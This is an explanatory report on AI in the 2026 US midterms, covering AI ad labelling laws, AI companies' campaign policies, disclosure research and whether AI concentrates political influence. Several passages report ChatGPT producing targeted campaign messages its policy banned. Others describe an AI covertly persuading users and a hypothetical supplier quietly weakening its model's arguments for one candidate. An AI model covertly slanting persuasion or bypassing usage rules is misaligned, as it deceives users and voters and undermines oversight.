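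In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and calling for legislation to override many of them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress has not passed the legislation.

Older federal campaign finance law may matter more to congressional candidates because it overrides many state rules on federal elections. The FEC says that sponsor notices on messages solely about federal candidates don't have to follow state disclaimer laws. A Senate candidate could argue that a state's AI label rule doesn't apply either. The state would probably answer that its rule prevents fraud, which federal law still allows states to do.

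### How many AI ads carried labels

The best count of AI ads in 2026 is in the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), which covers television, streaming and digital ads. The project's researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with AI disclaimers, and had their own coders look for AI visuals and deepfakes. The spending estimates come from AdImpact, a company that tracks ads, and exclude the cost of making the ads.

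| Count published in 2026 | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Share with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $20 million | 48% |
| September | 164 | $80 million | 31% |
| October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |

The October figures cover spending up to 11 October and appear in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Rogelberg reports that the project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 cycle. The percentages imply that only about 8 or 9 of the 56 ads added between September and October had labels.

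Some of the decline since May probably comes from how the researchers found the ads. Searching for disclaimers turns up only labelled ads, so the labelled share was likely to fall once coders started looking for unlabelled ones. Even 27% may be too high, since an AI-made ad that nobody noticed almost certainly had no label. In September, unlabelled ads made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, so campaigns spent about 60% more on the average unlabelled ad than on the average labelled one.

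An unlabelled ad can be legal if it ran in a state without a labelling law, ran outside the period the law covers, or used AI only for harmless background footage. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame the patchwork of state laws for the missing labels. The Associated Press's Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, found that ads were running without disclosure despite those laws. The published totals don't measure compliance, which would require checking each ad against the law of every state where it ran.

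Most large social media platforms also have disclosure rules for political ads. Google went further in November, after the election, when it clarified that advertisers may not use AI to impersonate public figures even if they disclose it (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI*). Google changed a general policy on unacceptable business practices, so it is not yet clear how strictly it will apply the change to campaigns.

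### What AI companies forbid

Some AI companies' rules are stricter than the law because they cover ordinary text. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services for political campaigning or lobbying. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced its general ban on campaign material with a narrower ban on deceptive political content and the use of its models to target voters. Google's policy for its generative AI tools bans deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes, but not campaign work in general.

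The same task can therefore be allowed by one company and banned by another. Under these policies, a campaign could use Claude or Gemini to draft an honest fundraising email to its whole list, but using ChatGPT would break OpenAI's rules. Asking Claude for a version aimed at mothers might break Anthropic's rules too. If a campaign runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, no company monitors what it writes.

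OpenAI has struggled to enforce its limits for years. Its 2023 policy banned producing campaign material in bulk, targeting it at particular demographics, and building campaign chatbots. But ChatGPT still wrote messages urging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. Researchers at the Mozilla Foundation later produced personalised campaign ads in about five minutes with an ordinary subscription. OpenAI did act in one prominent case in January 2024, when it suspended the developer of a bot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate.

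The Washington Post tested the rules again in 2026, and Slashdot quotes its findings. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote several fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, but it refused the same request around the start of September. It also wrote an email soliciting donations for a specific candidate, then refused the same request later that day.

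The Post found OpenAI subscriptions in the campaign finance filings of 39 congressional candidates. These candidates didn't necessarily break OpenAI's rules, since a campaign can use ChatGPT for research or to develop a policy. Only two said in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising, which OpenAI prohibits. A third candidate disclosed using AI to draft and personalise political messages or create synthetic media, but didn't name the software.

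About 30 PACs and parties had also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. That amount would cover about 27 people for a year if a subscription cost $30 a month per person.

Campaign filings don't show most AI use, because staff may use personal accounts and consultants' bills don't have to list the software used to write a script. Republican strategist Eric Wilson told the Post that people mostly use AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts, but that "no one is going to go around saying, 'I'm using AI.'" Consultants expected campaigns to leave more AI-made ads to super PACs, as they already do with negative ads.

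Wilson complained that the rules seem arbitrary. For example, ChatGPT is allowed to help a candidate work out a plan for early childhood education but not to write the social media post that promotes it. He has a point about honest posts, which are no more dangerous when AI drafts them. The case for strict limits is stronger for bots and targeted messages, because AI lets a campaign produce far more of them than its staff could. But a rule that ChatGPT enforces inconsistently mainly restrains the campaigns that choose to obey it. In October 2026, OpenAI set up an election "war room" to watch for violations of its terms and for models acting on their own (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*).

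### What AI labels do

An AI disclosure label could cost a fundraiser donations. In an experiment reported in *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues gave participants charity fundraising letters written by AI or by people. Both kinds of letter increased donations by similar amounts, with or without editing by the other. The increase disappeared when the researchers disclosed that AI had been involved, even if it had only edited a letter written by a person.

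In studies of persuasion, labeling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for various policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their minds. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was about as persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI as when it claimed to be human.

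The findings are compatible because changing an opinion and giving money are different decisions. A reader can judge an argument about college tuition without caring who wrote it. A person asked to donate also has to decide whether the sender is sincere and will use the money well, and may see an AI-written letter as a sign that the charity didn't make the effort to write its own. Giving also costs money, so a small loss of trust may prevent it.

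The donation result still needs to be tested on political donors. Committed partisans may trust their candidate enough to ignore a label, or may dislike AI enough to react more strongly than charity donors did. An effect can also lose statistical significance without falling to zero, so a labelled letter might still raise some money.

If the result holds in politics, fundraisers have a clear incentive to conceal their use of AI. Suppose staff time costs $40 an hour and a staff-written email takes three hours and raises $600, leaving $480. An AI-assisted email that takes one hour and raises the same amount leaves $560. If a label cut donations by 20%, the AI-assisted email would leave only $440. The campaign would do better to have staff write the email or to use AI without disclosing it, since the law rarely requires a label on text. Campaigns that disclosed their use of AI would be at a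 disadvantage, and donors who care about AI couldn't tell whether an unlabeled email used it.

Requiring labels on all AI-assisted emails would be hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished email whether AI helped write it. So many appeals would also carry the label that donors might stop noticing it. A rule that bots must identify themselves is easier to check, since an investigator can text the number and ask. It also gives voters information they can use immediately.

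Labels on deepfakes may protect voters less than legislators hope. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that misinformation in an ad may influence people even if they recognise it as AI. Many voters object to the fakes whether or not they are labelled. Greenwood cites an October 2026 survey by the consultants' association's foundation, in which 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. In the same survey, 84% said it was unacceptable for a campaign to use AI to imitate its own candidate's voice.

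## Whether these tools concentrate political influence

Predictive models, message testing and AI could concentrate political influence in several ways. Campaigns may keep contacting people who already give and vote, and rich campaigns may gain more from the tools than poor ones. Parties, vendors and AI companies may also gain power over the campaigns that depend on them. Each possibility needs its own evidence because one could occur without the others. For example, millions of people could give small amounts through a platform that one company controlled.

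### Who gets asked

Political recruiters favoured well-off people long before they had predictive scores. When they look for donors or volunteers, they approach people who seem likely to agree and to be useful. These people tend to resemble those who already take part, so recruitment widens the gap between active and inactive citizens, especially in giving money.

Human recruiters also favour people like themselves. Nall, Schneer and Carpenter (2018), in *Paths of Recruitment*, studied who signed an antislavery petition in New York in 1839 and a petition against the Iraq War in Wisconsin in 2005–6. They found that canvassers sought out similar people even when this made their routes inefficient. A model that sent canvassers to the most promising households might reduce this bias, but it could add another if most of those households were in richer streets.

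Ross and Spencer (2024), in *Voter Data, Democratic Inequality, and the Risk of Political Violence*, found that the gap between rich and poor in campaign contact widened after campaigns adopted voter data. They used surveys that asked people whether a campaign had contacted them. From the late 1970s to the early 1990s, the richest fifth were typically about 15 percentage points more likely to say yes than the poorest fifth. The gap was 16 points in 2006, 27 in 2010 and 28 in 2014.

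Turnout scores could produce this pattern even if nobody intended it. If a care worker misses an election because her shift runs late, her turnout score might fall from 55% to 45%. If the next campaign contacts only people above 50%, she won't get a reminder and will be a little more likely to miss that election too. Ross and Spencer point out that illness, inflexible jobs and rejected ballots affect poor people more often.

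Ross and Spencer also tested whether giving campaigns people's voting histories caused the fall in contact with poor people. In 16 states that began sharing these records in 2010, contact fell in that year's election and much further by 2014. But the trend was nearly the same in 20 states that had shared the records since at least 2004, so the new laws were probably not the main cause. Only Nebraska and Hawaii shared no records throughout the period, and two states are too few for a reliable comparison. Ross and Spencer acknowledge that they can't prove causation.

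The gap also shrank to 20 points in 2016, even though campaigns still used scores. Ross and Spencer attribute this to Donald Trump's efforts to reach less wealthy voters. Inequality in contact therefore depends partly on whom a candidate wants to reach. It may also depend on the kind of score. Donation scores favour people who have given before, but Democratic groups in Ohio used turnout scores to shift their attention from people who always vote to supporters who often don't.

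Newer surveys still show differences in whom campaigns contact. Pew Research Center (2021) reported that a campaign or allied group had contacted 84% of US citizens in the month before the 2020 election. The share was 87% among white citizens, 82% among Black citizens and 75% among Hispanic citizens, and the pattern largely held after adjusting for age, education and party. Half of nonvoters recalled little or no contact (Pew Research Center, *Half of nonvoters say they received little or no campaign outreach*), although people who don't follow politics may also be more likely to forget being contacted.

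Geography can matter more than any of these traits. Three weeks before the 2024 election, just over four in ten Americans said a presidential campaign had asked for their vote, compared with 62% in the seven battleground states, according to Good Morning America's *Close fight in the trenches*. The Electoral College produces that gap, and a better model of individual voters would not remove it.

### Small donors and large donors

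Online fundraising is the best evidence that campaigns now seek money from more than a few rich people. Small donors gave over $4 billion in the 2020 federal elections, up from $1 billion in 2016, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that supports public matching of small donations. In the second quarter of 2026, ActBlue reported 573,000 first-time donors and an average gift of $39.

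Small donors supply a substantial minority of the money congressional candidates raise. La Raja and Albert (2025), in *Are small donors the solution to democracy's problems?*, estimate that small donors have given these candidates $800 million to $1.5 billion in each cycle since 2018. Congressional candidates raised $3.8 billion in the 2024 cycle, according to the FEC's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025), so the small-donor share that cycle was between 21% and 39%.

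The share of money that comes from small donors varies widely between politicians and types of committee. An OpenSecrets newsletter put it at 27.6% for members of Congress as a whole and 72.7% for Marjorie Taylor Greene, the highest of any member. Trump's share fell from nearly half in 2020 to less than a third in his 2024 race, according to WHYY's *Trump's small-dollar donor fundraising is beset by confusion and fatigue*. Issue One, a group that seeks to reduce the role of money in politics, found that small donors provided only 13% of the money for leadership PACs, which members of Congress run alongside their own campaigns. MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, raised 96% of its money from people who gave at least $1 million, CBS News reports.

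Giving by the very rich has grown faster. In 2022, the 100 biggest donors outspent all small donors combined by 60%, according to the Brennan Center. Common Dreams reports that billionaires' spending rose from $16.6 million in the 2008 cycle to $3 billion in 2024. That year, 300 billionaires and their immediate families provided about 19% of the money in federal elections, according to a New York Times analysis cited in NationofChange's *How 300 billionaires poured $3 billion into the 2024 elections* (2026). They put another $433 million into the midterms by 1 March 2026, according to a progressive group's count in Fortune (2026).

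Donation scores are probably not the main reason for this growth. The Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010 opened the way for unlimited outside spending, and fundraisers already know without a model that billionaires can afford large gifts.

Small gifts don't always come from a broad public. An 85-year-old retiree in Bonica's study gave more than $648,000 in gifts that averaged about $83. The $200 threshold applies to each committee separately, so one person can be a small donor to hundreds of committees.

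La Raja and Albert found that small donors are richer, older, whiter and more educated than the average American, though less so than large donors. Their views on abortion, immigration, guns and the minimum wage are as extreme as those of large donors. Online fundraising has therefore spread influence to more people without making donors representative of voters. The smallest donors resemble voters most, so La Raja and Albert propose matching only the first $25 from people outside a candidate's district or state and matching donations from people inside it more generously.

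### Whether testing favours rich campaigns

A better message is worth more to a campaign that can show it to more people. In the earlier example based on Hewitt and colleagues' figures, testing messages was worthwhile for a campaign with $5 million for advertising but not for one with $100,000. With 50 times as much money, the richer campaign won 83 times as many votes.

That example probably exaggerates the advantage, because it assumes that the last dollar spent on an ad wins as many votes as the first. Voters who have already seen an ad 50 times probably respond to it less than new viewers do. Still, small campaigns seldom have enough recipients to tell a good fundraising email from a lucky one, so they miss some of the benefits of testing even when the software is free.

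AI helps poor campaigns by making writing, design and analysis cheaper, but it helps their opponents too. If it cut the price of an extra ad to $1,000, testing would pay off for the small campaign as well as the large one. But the large campaign would save money on many more ads, and would still win about 78 times as many votes.

Reaching people remains expensive. The texts that started the Wisconsin programme's conversations cost an estimated $55,000, while running the AI for those conversations would have cost about $500 at the rate Chen and colleagues paid. Hackenburg and colleagues, in their study of debaters and canvassers, note that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A rich campaign may therefore still beat a poor one that has a much better bot.

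Small campaigns could get these tools in 2026, but the evidence doesn't show that they caught up with larger ones. Ace Parsi's House campaign used text bots, and even the Republican National Committee spent only about $9,700 on OpenAI subscriptions. ActBlue had more than 20,000 campaigns and groups on its platform in mid-2026, up 51% from the same point in 2022, and said its newer products gave candidates the same tools as a presidential campaign. That growth shows demand for the platform but doesn't establish that the tools helped candidates with little money win.

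AI advertising was mostly well funded. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 AI-made ads with total spending of $137 million, an average of more than $600,000 each. Researchers are more likely to notice ads with large budgets, so the true average is lower. No published study appears to have tested whether AI narrowed the gap between rich and poor candidates in 2026.

Small campaigns could partly overcome the problem by sharing tests. Tech for Campaigns did this when it compared emails across four Virginia campaigns. A national party could test a message on millions of people and give the results to every candidate, but those candidates would depend more on the party.

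### Who controls the data and software

Parties can't keep the most useful information about voters to themselves. Of the 49 states that register voters, 46 give or sell people's voting histories to candidates and parties, according to Ross and Spencer, and most provide the files free. A candidate the party dislikes can therefore get the main input to a turnout score, or buy a finished file from a vendor such as L2.

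The party's own file is still valuable because it contains phone numbers, support scores and notes from past campaigns. A well-run party can reduce inequality between candidates by sharing the file, since it gives a candidate for county office data they could not afford to collect. Control over access also gives party officials power over candidates in a primary.

A party that controls the voter file can cut off a candidate's access to it, as the Democratic National Committee did to Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign in December 2015. The committee acted after a software fault let Sanders's staff see Hillary Clinton's voter data. His campaign lost access even to information that its own volunteers had collected, about six weeks before the Iowa caucuses. Sanders sued, and the committee restored access within two days.

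A few months later, the Florida Democratic Party refused to give its voter file to Tim Canova, who was challenging Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz, then the national party's chair. The state party's policy was to refuse anyone challenging a sitting Democratic member of Congress, but it made an exception for Canova after the refusal drew criticism. Because the policy favoured incumbents whatever their challengers had done, it is clearer evidence of gatekeeping than the Sanders dispute, which began with a real breach of confidential data.

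Fundraising platforms have a different kind of power, because many donors have saved their card details with ActBlue or WinRed. A campaign that loses access to its platform has to persuade those donors to enter their details again elsewhere. ActBlue removed 50 groups under rules meant to protect donors, but a platform could also remove a legitimate candidate whom its managers disliked.

Advertising platforms can affect every party at once, as Google and Meta did when they stopped carrying political ads in the European Union. This may have reduced rich parties' advantage, but it also shows how much power the companies have.

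### AI companies as suppliers

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich companies, campaigns and governments might get the best systems and use them against weaker opponents. But even if everyone had equal access, power could pass to the companies that build the systems, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

Suppose two candidates each hold 10,000 conversations using the same AI, and each conversation is worth 0.02 votes. Both gain 200 votes, so neither gets ahead. If the company providing the AI then makes it avoid facts when arguing for one candidate, the AI might lose more than half its effect for that candidate, as Lin and colleagues' AI did in Canada. That candidate would gain about 80 votes and fall 120 behind, even though neither campaign changed anything, and the losing campaign might never find out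 why.

Companies also influence how truthful the conversations are. People are poor at noticing false claims, so accuracy depends largely on those who build and deploy the AI.

Competition limits the power of the companies that supply persuasive models. Several companies offer them, and campaigns can also run downloadable models themselves. A campaign that gets poor results or a refusal from one company can switch to another. The suppliers' power would be more dangerous if one company's model were much more persuasive than the rest, or if all the leading companies refused the same candidates.

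AI companies already decide which campaign tasks they allow, but there appears to be no published evidence that a major company has deliberately given one party's campaigns a weaker model. The experiment in which a general assistant covertly tried to persuade users found little effect on their views. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

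### Money from the AI industry

AI companies and investors also have political influence through donations, whether or not their products persuade anyone. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that they had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors ahead of the midterms. The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The industry's total political giving is probably higher, because CBS News also lists Brockman and his wife among the largest donors to MAGA Inc., which isn't an AI industry group.

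The $180 million is evidence that AI has created rich and politically active donors, but not that AI tools concentrate influence. The money would have the same effect if the donors had made it in oil. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political spending, compares the industry's strategy with those of cryptocurrency, oil and drug companies.

The Campaign Legal Center argues that such spending drowns out the public, and cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. The donors say the policies they are defending would benefit the country. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, calls for national rules, arguing that conflicting state laws would slow American companies and help China. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The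 company argued that AI developers have a responsibility to support good policy.

These groups disagree about regulation, so the $180 million doesn't all support the same policies. But both sides can spend sums on making their case that few other people could afford. A donation alone isn't evidence that a politician changed position, because donors often choose candidates who already agree with them. The money can still help those candidates win.

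### Two formal models

Economists have used mathematical models to study how politicians would use cheaper or more precise persuasion. In *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, Eldar and Hidir (2025) study which voters a politician should show ads to. In their model, two politicians have fixed policies and each wants to maximise their lead in votes. The ads are truthful and prompt people to learn which policy they prefer. The politicians know a group's average views but not each member's. People vote only if they prefer one side strongly enough to justify the effort.

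In one example, Lucy leans towards candidate A and has a 73% chance of voting for A. An ad has an 80% chance of confirming her view, which would raise her chance of voting for A to about 80%. But it has a 20% chance of giving her doubts, which would lower it to about 39%. On average, her chance falls to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 39%, or about 72%. Candidate A would do better to show the ad only to Ryan, who leans equally strongly towards candidate B, because it would make him slightly less likely to vote for B.

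The result depends on how much effort voting takes. If low effort is more common than high effort, as earlier survey research suggests, each politician should target the opponent's supporters. If high effort is more common, each should target their own. This offers an explanation for negative campaigning without assuming that voters are irrational. The result doesn't apply to turnout reminders, which can make supporters more likely to vote without giving them any reason to reconsider.

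The two politicians in Eldar and Hidir's model have equally good tools, so the model can explain who gets targeted but not whether the rich gain power. Eldar and Hidir raise the danger of control by a wealthy elite only in their conclusion, where they also suggest that microtargeting could help smaller movements find an audience.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support for its policy and can pay to change public opinion. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones. The group doesn't know which policy it will want next year, so it benefits from keeping opinion near an even split, where it can cheaply win a majority for either side. When persuasion gets cheaper, the group moves opinion toward an even split faster.

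A group that faces a rival has a reason to build a large majority for its policy, because a large majority is expensive to reverse. Suppose two groups take turns in power and each values getting its preferred policy at $100 million. Suppose also that shifting opinion by 20 points costs $100 million, and that the cost rises with the square of the shift. A group can then protect its policy by raising support to 70%, because its rival would gain nothing by paying to reverse the majority. If AI cut the cost by 75%, the same $100 million would buy a 40-point shift, and support would have to reach 90% to be safe. If the cost fell by more than 84%, even unanimous support would not be safe, and both groups would again prefer an evenly divided public.

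In this example, neither group gains a lasting advantage over the other, but whichever group is in power can more easily get public consent for what it already wants. The public loses influence even though the rivals have equal access to AI.

The model's assumptions make that danger look greater than current experiments suggest. In the model, only the ruling group persuades people during its turn, and opinion then stays the same until someone pays to change it. In real elections, opponents argue back at the same time. The effects of AI conversations also mostly fade within months, so a government would have to keep paying to maintain a majority.

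### What data would separate these explanations

To find out whether models make contact more unequal, researchers need campaigns' contact lists and records of the people campaigns chose to skip. They could compare each list with the one a simple rule would produce, such as contacting everyone who voted in two of the last four elections. If both lists left out the same share of poor people, the models would not be adding to the inequality.

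A party could test whether AI helps its poorly funded campaigns by offering tools and training to a random half of them. The sample would need to be large because fundraising varies so much. If one standard deviation in the amount raised were a factor of about 2.7, a trial with 100 campaigns in each half could reliably detect only increases of about 50% or more. Researchers could detect smaller gains by adjusting for what each campaign had raised beforehand. They would also need a separate trial that offered the tools to well-funded campaigns, since the gap between the two groups could grow even if poorly funded campaigns benefited.

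Studying gatekeeping would require data on refusals. Parties, vendors and platforms could publish how many candidates and groups they turned away, why, and how long any suspensions lasted. Researchers could then check whether primary challengers lost access more often than incumbents accused of similar violations.

Outsiders can test AI suppliers for bias without their cooperation by sending identical requests on behalf of rival candidates. With 1,000 requests for each side and a refusal rate of about one in eight, they could reliably detect a difference in refusal rates of roughly 4 percentage points. They would also need to compare how persuasive the answers were, because a company could weaken a model's arguments without making it refuse.

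To measure the influence of the industry's money, researchers could compare legislators who had taken similar positions on AI before the donations began. If those who later received support from industry groups came to favour the donors' policies more than the others did, that would be some evidence that the money changed their positions. Comparing similar candidates in close races could help show whether the money changed who won.
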